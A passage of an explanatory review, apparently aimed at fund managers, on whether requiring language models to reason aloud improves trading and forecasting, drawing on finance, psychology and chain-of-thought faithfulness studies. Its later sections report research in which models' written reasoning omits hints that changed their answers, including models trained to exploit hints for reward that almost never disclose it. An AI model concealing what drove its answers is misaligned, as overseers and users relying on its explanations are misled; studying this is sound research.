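The labels in this test are readers' judgments of how the share price would probably react to each sentence, and nobody checked them against actual prices. A model that disagrees with the readers could therefore be the better investor. For example, the readers generally labelled even a 1% rise in sales as positive. Models that reasoned at length sometimes called it neutral because the rise was so small, and Vamvourellis and Mehta accept that this is sound economics.

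Even knowing the news in advance may not help investors much. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal* and let them bet on the market. They got the direction right 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money. The same news can also move prices in opposite directions. Strong employment figures may raise share prices when inflation is falling but lower them when investors fear higher interest rates.

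An explanation could help with that problem by letting the model take into account what investors already expect. The 4,845 sentences can't show whether it does, because each is presented alone, without prices or background. The three models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so a fund should repeat the test on the model it uses now.

### Whether better-argued reasons make better trades

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), Huang, Alrassan and colleagues tested whether the quality of written reasons predicts results. They gave copies of GPT-5 mini different roles, such as value investor or risk manager, and had them propose portfolios for the coming quarter. In many runs, the copies then criticised each other's proposals and revised their own. Another model graded the written arguments on logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and claims about cause and effect.

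Across 210 runs, this grade had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with the return. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, though with this many runs the true correlation with the Sharpe ratio could still be as high as about 0.2. Stricter prompts raised the average grade from 0.72 to 0.84 but did not consistently increase returns. A fund that always chose the best-argued proposal would therefore have had little reason to expect higher returns.

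The strictest prompts did change what the models bought. These prompts required numbered claims, evidence for each claim, and a link from every holding to the claims behind it. The portfolios held 17% of their money in cash, compared with 8% under basic prompts, and their volatility fell from 21% to 18%, mostly because of the extra cash. The average quarterly return was almost the same, at 4.1% compared with 4.2% under basic prompts.

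Requiring a model to give reasons may therefore make it more cautious without changing its accuracy. A fund could get much the same effect more cheaply by holding more cash. These simulations also cover quarters from 2021 to 2025, and GPT-5 mini's training data may have included the outcomes of some of them.

In *Reasoning Into Confidence* (2026), Theo Sitjar switched a written chain of thought on and off in a language model that traded an S&P 500 index fund. According to Chen and Wang, the chain of thought did not improve trading performance overall, or how well the model's stated confidence matched its results.

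### A live test in Spain

The most favourable evidence for reasoning comes from *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a paper by staff of Spain's securities regulator, writing in their own names. Each month in a live test from April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index. They then simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and shorting the five lowest. The models produced their scores before the returns occurred, so the returns couldn't have been in their training data.

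The researchers obtained the scores in three ways. The first used a simple prompt that requested scores without specifying a method. The second used a structured prompt that prescribed a formula with six weighted categories, such as 20% for valuation and 15% for recent news and analysts' opinions. In the third, people reviewed the structured answers and had the model correct its arithmetic, outdated figures and misunderstandings. The paper calls this third method "chain-of-thought reasoning", but human review is what distinguishes it from the other two.

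| Method | Monthly return above the index | Shares whose direction against the index the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt with human corrections | 3.04% | 57.1% |

Returns rose at each step on all four platforms. ChatGPT's monthly return rose from −0.7% to 1.5% and then 3.0%. If these gains lasted, they would be very large and would far exceed any loss from reasoning in the other studies.

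The gains don't show that reasoning helps, though. Every version of the test required explanations, since even the simple prompt required a worked table for one company, with the formula and the raw value of every variable. The structured prompt mainly added a good formula. About four-fifths of the formula's weight is on figures that a spreadsheet could handle, such as price-to-earnings ratios and sales growth. A fund could enter the correct figures and get most of the score without a language model. It might have earned the same returns that way, but the test didn't compare the results with a spreadsheet's.

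The human corrections are even harder to interpret. People tend to look harder at a score that surprises them, so the reviewers' own opinions about the companies may have influenced the results. The corrections sometimes continued after the first trading day of the month, although the reviewers used only information from before it. The test also doesn't include the same people picking shares alone, or the models checking their own work without help, so it can't separate the value of written reasoning from the value of having a financial expert spend time on the task.

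Ten months is also a very short test period. The corrections added 0.8 percentage points a month on average, but ChatGPT's average return with corrections has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The four platforms scored the same companies in the same months, with the same formula in two of the three versions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests would be. The providers also updated their models repeatedly during the test.

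The share of correct forecasts is less encouraging than the returns. Across all 35 companies, it rose by 2.5 percentage points with the formula, then fell by 0.8 when people corrected the reasoning. One platform made 350 forecasts with each method, so the standard error of each share is about 2.7 points even if the forecasts were independent. The corrections may have improved only the ten extreme scores that determined the portfolio, or the extra return may have been luck.

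Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk cite an older paper, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024), in which Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev also found that language models can extract valuable information from company accounts, particularly with structured inputs. But careful analysis could improve earnings forecasts and still add nothing to returns, because traders can compete away a rise in share prices by predicting it, but not a rise in earnings.

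### The errors that written working exposed

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk list 22 kinds of reasoning error in four groups. This list may be more useful to a fund than the returns they report.

| Group | Examples from the test |
|---|---|
| Finding data | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for Amadeus IT Group; combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price |
| Understanding finance | Treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign; turned the word "overvalued" into a ratio of 22 |
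| Calculating | Gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct answer was 0.56; replaced missing earnings with zero |
| Checking and disclosing | Admitted an error and kept using the wrong figure; gave every bank the same default score of 0.85 |

A person who saw the working could redo the sum behind the score of 0.71, whereas the score alone would give them no reason to doubt it. No test of hidden reasoning can measure this benefit of requiring an explanation, because it depends on someone reading the reply. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend that models show every intermediate calculation and give a source for every figure, and that people check both.

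Written working doesn't show everything behind a model's answer. One model gave a score of 0.72 and then couldn't reproduce the factors behind it. Even a tidy calculation may not be the one that produced the score. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose not to report how often each error occurred, because the rates depend so heavily on the prompt and the model. They found fewer errors in later versions of the models, but some remained as of January 2026. Without error rates, a fund can't work out whether checking the working is worth an analyst's salary.

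The type of task probably matters more than whether the model explains itself. Labelling one sentence of news takes a single judgment, and explaining itself made GPT-4.1 worse at it. Scoring a company from a dozen figures involves looking things up and doing arithmetic, and showing the working lets someone spot and fix mistakes. A fund that needs both could ask for the news label alone and require full working for the calculation.

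The table sets out the main studies and separates changes in hidden reasoning from changes in the explanation that researchers demanded.

| Study | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Wang, full year | More hidden reasoning, same models, 241 days | No reliable gain or loss in nine tests | Could reliably detect only effects of about 16–48% a year or more |
| Chen and Wang, repeated dates | More hidden reasoning, three runs each | DeepSeek lost 9.0 basis points a day on masked news | 68 days of returns; one of nine comparisons |
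| Sodha | Direct model against a different model with hidden reasoning | Reasoning model did much worse | Models differ in other ways; 512 tokens for the whole list |
| Yu and colleagues | 21 models, all writing thoughts before trading | No consistent advantage for reasoning models | 50 days; no model traded without writing first |
| Cheng and colleagues | Different amounts of reasoning at different market speeds | Better choice of tenders, but missed deadlines | Simulated market |
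| Vamvourellis and Mehta | Demanded explanation before the label, after it or not at all | Explaining first lowered F1 | Labels record human judgment, not returns |
| Huang and colleagues | Demanded arguments of varying strictness | Quality of argument didn't predict returns | Past quarters that the model may have known about |
| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | Simple prompt, then a formula, then human corrections | Monthly excess return rose from 0.35% to 2.24% and 3.04% | Ten months; no test of reasoning by itself |

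## Evidence from outside finance on what explanation costs

Trading returns are so noisy that a fund could wait decades to learn whether asking for reasons lowers them. Tasks with clear right answers can show an effect much sooner. Psychologists used such tasks to study this in people long before computer scientists did so with language models.

### Describing a face

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a short video of a bank robbery and then gave them 20 minutes of unrelated work. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, while the rest did another task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber from eight photographs of people who fitted much the same description. Of those who had described him, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of the others. In a second version, people wrote the description straight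 after the video and then waited 20 minutes, and the figures were 49% and 71%. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. For *Registered Replication Report* (2014), many laboratories repeated both versions using methods they had fixed in advance. Describing the robber just before seeing the photographs lowered correct choices by 16 percentage points, while doing so 20 minutes earlier lowered them by only 4 points. Meissner and Brigham pooled the existing studies in 2001. Their estimate, cited in *Why do words hurt*, amounts to a correlation of about 0.12 between describing a face and failing to recognise it, or a gap of about 12 percentage points if half of all people choose correctly.

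These experiments always included the robber among the photographs, so anyone who answered "none of them" was wrong. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes pointed out in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* that describing a face might make people more cautious without making them worse at telling the robber from an innocent person. They therefore added line-ups without the robber. Students who wrote descriptions straight after the video identified the robber slightly more often than the others (52% against 49%) and an innocent person slightly less often (9% against 11%), but chance could explain both differences. Students who wrote them 20 minutes later were worse at telling guilty from innocent. Smith and Flowe reported in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect* that people were also worse at this after giving a standard description.

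A fund can undo a model's added caution by lowering the score at which it trades, but changing that threshold won't help if reasoning has made the model worse at telling good trades from bad ones. The strictest prompts in Huang and colleagues' simulated portfolios seem to have made the model more cautious, since it held more cash.

### Jam and basketball

In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their university subject. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the ratings of students who wrote about their subject had a correlation of 0.55 with those of expert tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote about the jams. In a second study, 243 students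 chose university courses. Both those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course agreed less with expert opinion.

The jam study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they gave their reasons from memory. In an early version, five students wrote about each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much. Also, a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't obviously made a mistake.

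The accuracy of a forecast doesn't depend on taste. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on tournament prediction contests, describes an experiment that Halberstadt and Levine published in 1999. Self-described basketball experts predicted the winners of eight games in the American college tournament, in 1995 and again in 1996. Some listed three reasons for each prediction, while the others went with their gut feelings. The experts who gave reasons were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the others, a statistically significant difference. The betting market was right 78.1% of the time.

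This is the experiment on people that comes closest to investing, because the participants forecast real events that a market had already priced. But the 5.2-point difference is less than half a game out of eight, and the result comes from only 16 games. If listing reasons led people to back underdogs, doing so might have improved their forecasts in a year with more upsets. Neither group came close to matching the market.

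### Fifteen strings of letters

Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, 2024) used this research to look for tasks on which a chain of thought makes language models perform worse. They chose six tasks that people had done worse on when they deliberated, created much larger versions of them, and tested models with and without reasoning. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | Guessing | Answer only | Reasoning first |
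|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new string follow the same pattern as 15 examples? | 50% | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Which of five photographs shows the same person? | 20% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| How many passes does it take to learn ten labels? | – | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Do two statements contradict each other? | 50% | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| How much water makes two tilted cups spill at the same angle? | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Which of four flats is best, when one is clearly better? | 25% | 80% | 87% |

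In the first task, a computer builds strings by following arrows between six points. Each arrow adds a letter, and any route from start to finish spells a valid string. The model is given 15 valid strings, including FDXDC, DGBDC, FDQXDC and DZGBDMR, and has to classify a new string as valid or invalid. Half of the new strings are valid, and the other half are made invalid by changing one letter of a valid string.

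One of the new strings was DGBDQC, which is valid. When GPT-4o reasoned about it, it wrote that all the examples had seven letters, noted that DGBDQC has six, and answered no. But nine of the 15 examples have five or six letters. A better clue is that every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC also appears somewhere in the examples (DQ is in FDQXDC, for instance). A model that responds to such pairs can get the answer right without being able to state any rule.

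Other models lost less. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 68.0% to 62.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The biggest loss in the paper, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. On a sample of 440 strings, GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering directly, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. But in another test with 440 strings, GPT-4o itself fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned first, so reasoning probably accounts for most of the gap between the two models.

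The second task used 500 sets of computer-generated faces. Within each set, every face had the same age group, hair colour and five other listed features, so a short description would fit all of them. All six models did worse when they reasoned first, although one model's drop could have been due to chance.

In the third task, the model had to learn whether each of ten vehicles belonged to a warm or a cold climate. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers", indicated the right label for eight vehicles and the wrong one for two. Each vehicle also had a unique number plate. The model guessed all ten labels, received the correct answers, and had to repeat the list until it made no mistakes. GPT-4o soon learned the label for each number plate without reasoning, but with reasoning it kept returning to the climate feature and stayed at about eight out of ten.

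The test only asked about the same ten vehicles, so it rewarded memorising. With an eleventh vehicle, the number plate would be useless, but the climate rule would still be right about 80% of the time. In markets, memorising past exceptions is overfitting, so a fund might prefer the model that got stuck. This result is therefore weak evidence against reasoning in trading.

### Why the other three tasks showed no consistent harm

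Liu and colleagues think people and models have different limits. In the logic task, the people in the original study had no training in logic, so trying to explain how two contradictory statements might both be true misled them. Language models have read a lot of logic, and reasoning let them use it. Even so, reasoning lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by about four to eight points on the two sets of everyday sentences.

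People do better on the cup task when they imagine tilting the cups than when they think in words. A model has no experience of handling cups, so it had no such skill for reasoning in words to disrupt. This test included only 100 problems, though, so it could easily have missed a loss of several points.

Participants in the original flat-choosing study saw 48 statements for four seconds each and had to choose from memory, whereas a model can reread every statement and add up the good and bad points. When one flat was clearly better, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81% to 95%. Deliberation may not worsen people's choices either. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 people in which about 60% chose the best option, whether they deliberated, were distracted or chose at once.

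All six tasks come from research on when thinking hurts performance, so they can't show how often reasoning harms models in general. Liu and colleagues checked their results against 378 comparisons from an earlier survey. None of the 100,000 random samples they drew from those comparisons had as large an average drop in performance as their own tests.

### Where models gain from reasoning

In that survey, Sprague and colleagues (2024) found that a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. On a broad test of general knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. They tested older models, which reasoned only when prompted, but the pattern fits the results on flats and logic.

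Choosing between gambles also involves arithmetic. A 40% chance of $100 is worth $40 on average, more than a guaranteed $30. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that models make such choices almost perfectly when they reason first. Without reasoning, their choices are erratic and sometimes don't depend on the probabilities at all. Investors rarely know the probabilities, but a fund that already has estimates should probably let the model reason before choosing.

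Newer models give mixed results even on simple tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight fairly small models on tasks such as counting letters and spotting palindromes. With no examples in the prompt, turning on thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. Thinking made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on the four tasks it already did nearly perfectly. DeepSeek-R1-32B did better with thinking on several tasks, but its "non-thinking" setting didn't stop it reasoning, so that comparison is hard to interpret.

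Given four examples, Qwen recognised 91% of real palindromes without thinking, but only 77% with thinking. It correctly rejected almost every other string in both cases. Thinking seems to have made it less likely to call a string a palindrome, rather than worse at telling palindromes from other strings.

### Reasoning and social stereotypes

Lenders may care more about bias than about palindromes. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of words and had them attach one of two names or groups to each word. For example, a model might have to choose "Ben" or "Julia" for each word about careers or families. The score was:

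bias = (share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

Apsel and Jones tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores about 0.

| Model family | Standard | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
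| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Apsel and Jones report reductions of up to 91%. The reduction averaged about 69% for both GPT and Claude, but Gemini and Llama showed no significant change. The Claude figures are better evidence than the GPT figures, which compare two different models.

They had expected reasoning to weaken stereotypes because it seemed to disrupt the use of learned associations in the letter-string task. If so, it should also weaken harmless associations, such as the link between "cause" and bad events, but a second experiment found no such change in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may instead bring in values that developers taught the models. A lender shouldn't assume that reasoning would also make its decisions fairer, since a model might recognise a test about stereotypes more easily than a biased pattern in loan applications.

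### Why reasoning might do harm

One explanation is that reasoning draws attention to whatever is easiest to put into words. Wilson and Schooler suggested that a jam taster may write about chunkiness because it is easy to describe, and then give it too much weight. Wilson and colleagues found some support for this in witnesses' descriptions of the robber. After a delay, less of the description was specific to him and more could have fitted almost anyone. GPT-4o's false rule about seven-letter strings and its continued use of the climate rule look like the same problem. The remedy worked for the climate rule too, since reasoning no longer did any harm when Liu and colleagues firmly told the model to match number plates.

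Two of their other tests fit this explanation badly. When they told GPT-4o to look at pairs of letters in the strings, its accuracy with reasoning rose only to 68%, far below its score without reasoning. They also ran an easier face test in which the five candidates had different descriptions. If faces were hard only because words couldn't separate them, reasoning should have done less harm here, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32% with reasoning, a bigger loss than in the original test. Long written answers may give a model more chances to make a mistake and then build on it.

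Reasoning might also replace a good first judgement with a worse one. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, and that a contrary reason can change their minds just because it is easy to think of. The clearest numbers come from the palindrome test, whose statistics imply that, with four examples, thinking changed about 55 of Qwen's 800 answers from right to wrong and only about two from wrong to right. But the answers with and without thinking came from separate runs, so nobody knows whether the model ever reached the right answer while thinking and then abandoned it. A researcher could find out by recording an answer before and after the reasoning.

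Overconfidence has the least support. The experiments on people don't show that listing reasons makes someone surer than the evidence warrants. In Wilson and colleagues' test of immediate descriptions, witnesses who described the robber were at least as reliable at every level of confidence as those who didn't. Wilson and Schooler thought that evaluating many attributes made people's opinions more moderate, so they distinguished less between the options. If a fund buys the top ten shares out of 100, scores that bunch together could do as much harm as scores that are too extreme, because small errors decide which shares it buys when the scores are close.

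The basketball chapter offers another explanation, which matters more for forecasting. When people give reasons, the specific facts that come to mind can lead them to neglect base rates, meaning how often something happens in general. The chapter also describes a study by Kiesler and colleagues in which the people who knew most about basketball were the worst at picking winners. Their stated reasons showed that they relied on what they knew about particular teams and gave too little weight to past performance.

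### Readable models in medicine

Models that predict from tables of data don't reason in words, so none of these explanations applies to them. For them, requiring explanations usually means replacing an opaque model with a readable one. Outside finance, readable models often perform about as well as opaque ones, as they did on New York's electrical grid and in Kruschel and colleagues' 20 datasets.

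In the best-known medical case, from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a readable rule-based model trained on the same data included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern arose because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home on the basis of this pattern would have endangered them. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern and couldn't be sure of removing it, so they preferred logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

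In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used a GA2M, an additive model that includes a few pairs of inputs. A doctor could find the part about asthma and correct it. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, so the early choice of logistic regression had given up accuracy that a better readable model could have kept.

The asthma pattern would also have passed McAuliffe's test on held-out data, because the held-out patients had received the same intensive care. A lender could make a similar mistake. If its staff had always phoned borrowers after a first missed payment and helped them catch up, a model might learn that one missed payment is harmless. The lender might then stop the calls. A person reading the model might notice the error, which testing on more data from the same period wouldn't reveal.

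### What markets share with these tasks

Financial experiments haven't directly tested most of these effects, so applying them to trading is an inference. The letter-string task is most like a forecast that depends on many weak clues at once. Suppose a fund shows a language model 15 past cases in which a share fell, each with dozens of figures, and asks whether a new case looks similar. Reasoning might lead the model to rely on one simple feature that the cases don't share. Chen and Wang's trading test can't show whether this happens, because its models received no past cases with known outcomes.

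Explaining forecasts based on news probably carries the same risk the basketball experts faced. If a model writes three sentences about falling freight rates and a large loan, its forecast may not account for the fact that share prices often already reflect such news. The fund could add the base rate to the prompt, such as how often shares fell after similar news, and check whether explanations still make the forecasts worse.

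Other parts of the job, such as comparing companies on a dozen known figures or calculating an expected return from stated probabilities, look more like choosing between flats or gambles. They need arithmetic, so reasoning is more likely to help.

Markets are harder to predict than any of these tasks. On the letter strings, GPT-4o beat guessing by 37.5 points without reasoning but by only 14.4 points with it, a loss of about 62% of its advantage. If a fund that is right on 51% of its bets lost the same proportion of its advantage, its success rate would fall to about 50.4%. The fund would need roughly 100,000 independent bets with reasoning and another 100,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would probably have lost most of its profit long before then.

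## Whether the steps a model shows are the steps it used

A language model can give a good answer after reasoning that looks illogical to a person. If this happens often, a fund that insists on sensible reasoning will reject good trades. But reasoning can look wrong for several reasons, and a model can also write sensible reasoning that it didn't use to reach its answer.

Suppose the hypothetical fund's language model gives the shipping company a low score, the fund shorts the shares and the price falls. Any of these could lie behind the score:

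| Situation | What the model wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sound but unfamiliar | Scrap steel is cheap, so owners will keep old ships at sea and freight rates will fall | Every step is right, but the manager has never heard the argument |
| Unreadable but useful | Fragments, symbols and sudden changes of language | The text helped the model work out the score, though no person can follow it |
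| Readable but not the cause | Freight rates are falling and a large loan is due | The company scored low because it came last in the list |
| Wrong | The company owes $900 million | It owes $90 million, and the price fell for another reason |

A manager can check the scrap-steel argument step by step, and would lose a good trade by rejecting it as odd. The debt error was lucky once but will cost money if the model keeps misreading accounts. Ordinary research can distinguish the two. But learning that the company's place in the list produced the score, or that a page of fragments was useful, takes experiments on the model because reading the text can't reveal either.

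Requiring plain English could lower a fund's results only if the fragments are useful, because the requirement might remove something the model needs. In the other three situations the text is already readable.

### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

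faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted option

If a hint changes 150 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 60 of those cases, the rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they planted cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning.

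In 2025 Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length isn't a sign of candor. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A fund that trains a model on simulated profits could have the same problem. If its backtest accidentally includes the next day's prices, the model may learn to use them but explain its trades by something else, such as freight rates.

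Young then tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions. Hints written into the prompt changed the answer about a third of the time, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended on the hint but had little to do with model size.

| What the hint told the model | Switches where the reasoning acknowledged it |
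|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models acknowledged least are also the most likely to appear in a fund's prompts. A prompt may include last week's score for the shipping company, or a note that the chief strategist dislikes the shares. The model could repeat the old score or agree with the strategist, and justify its answer with facts about freight.

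DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 75% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. A fund shouldn't assume that a model's published rate is fixed. It can run its own test by scoring the same companies with and without a sentence about the strategist's opinion. It should also score them twice without the sentence to see how much scores vary from run to run.

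All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the results may overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The rate for helpful hints may be more relevant to a fund, since most of what it puts in a prompt is meant to help.

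The newest models don't show a consistent trend in faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the leading developers had published by mid-October. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models on these figures.

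### What a missing hint means

A chain of thought can leave something out without being false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model performs a vast number of operations, so any account a few paragraphs long has to omit most of them. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, many passed, including more than half for some models.

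This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it won't reassure a fund manager much. If the strategist's opinion changed the score, the manager needs to know that, even if the rest of the explanation is true.

Conversely, a model's reasoning can mention a hint without showing that the model relied on it. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. One method first searched for key phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 97% by the first method and 54% by the second. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but their reasoning often seemed to reach the professor's answer independently.

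Searching for key phrases alone, Young found that the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the final reply. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its replies. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know, but the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for anything else. Either way, a fund manager who reads only the reply will usually miss the hint's influence.

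Unfaithful reasoning also appears when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the models leaned towards "yes" before they wrote the arguments.

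A fund can easily run this test itself by asking whether the shipping company will do better than a rival, then asking in a new conversation whether the rival will do better than the shipping company. If the model gives a good argument for each, neither argument deserves much weight.

### Whether the text does any work

Written reasoning may still affect a model's answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five models reason about difficult multiple-choice questions. They then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length and made the models answer immediately. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, across the five models and two sets of questions.

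| Text the model received | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Its reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Its own reasoning with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

If the models had only needed extra time to compute, random tokens would have helped about as much as real reasoning. They did not, so the content clearly affected the answer. No person could follow the shuffled text, yet it still helped a little, presumably because it contained the right words in the wrong order. In this experiment, it helped much less than the readable original.

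On the harder set of questions, reasoning also changed 7–11% of answers from right to wrong. The models became more confident as they reasoned, whether or not they were right, so a manager can't use rising confidence to tell good reasoning from bad.

The text can matter overall even if a particular step doesn't. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models on questions paired with correct answers but deliberately wrong reasoning. One question asked where else a man worked while a university employed him in 1965 and 1966. The model cited a job he held in February 1959, then correctly named a museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The step it wrote can't have led to that answer. Wrong reasoning of this kind didn't consistently make the models less accurate, and correct reasoning led to correct answers on only 28% of the test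 problems.

These were very small models that had learned to imitate wrong steps, so they can't show how often large models do the same. They do show that a right answer doesn't prove the steps before it were right, and that a wrong step doesn't prove the answer is wrong.

The written reasoning probably matters more on harder tasks. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue that a model has to reason in writing to solve a sufficiently difficult problem, but may already have the answer to an easy one and add the reasoning afterwards. A fund therefore has more reason to trust a long valuation than three sentences explaining why a headline is bad news. But the set of easy problems is growing. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier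 models could.

### Unreadable reasoning

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) is the best-known evidence that models benefit from text people can't read. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included long stretches of gibberish. Models did worse when they had to answer from only the readable parts of their reasoning, which suggested that the gibberish was helping.

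Much of the gibberish seems to have come from a faulty setup. Jose had used R1 through Targon, one of several companies that host the model. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment through another host, Novita, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both versions used 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read.

| | Targon | Novita |
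|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partly correct.) R1 did better without the gibberish, which suggests that it didn't need it. On the questions where Targon's version was least readable, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper doesn't support some of its claims.

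Jose still thinks the models got some use out of the unreadable text, and they may have. But deleting part of an argument removes its content as well as its strange wording, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the model needed the strange wording. It might have done just as well with the same content in plain English.

Another of Jose's experiments comes closer to testing whether readable reasoning makes a model less accurate. Jose generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and compared the accuracy of the readable and unreadable attempts. Overall, there was very little correlation between readability and accuracy, although on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with readability.

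In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers trained small models on mathematics and found that several setups, especially those with a lot of randomness in word choice, produced models that were highly accurate but wrote nonsensical tokens. The nonsense may have helped the models, or it may have persisted because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise a few stray words.

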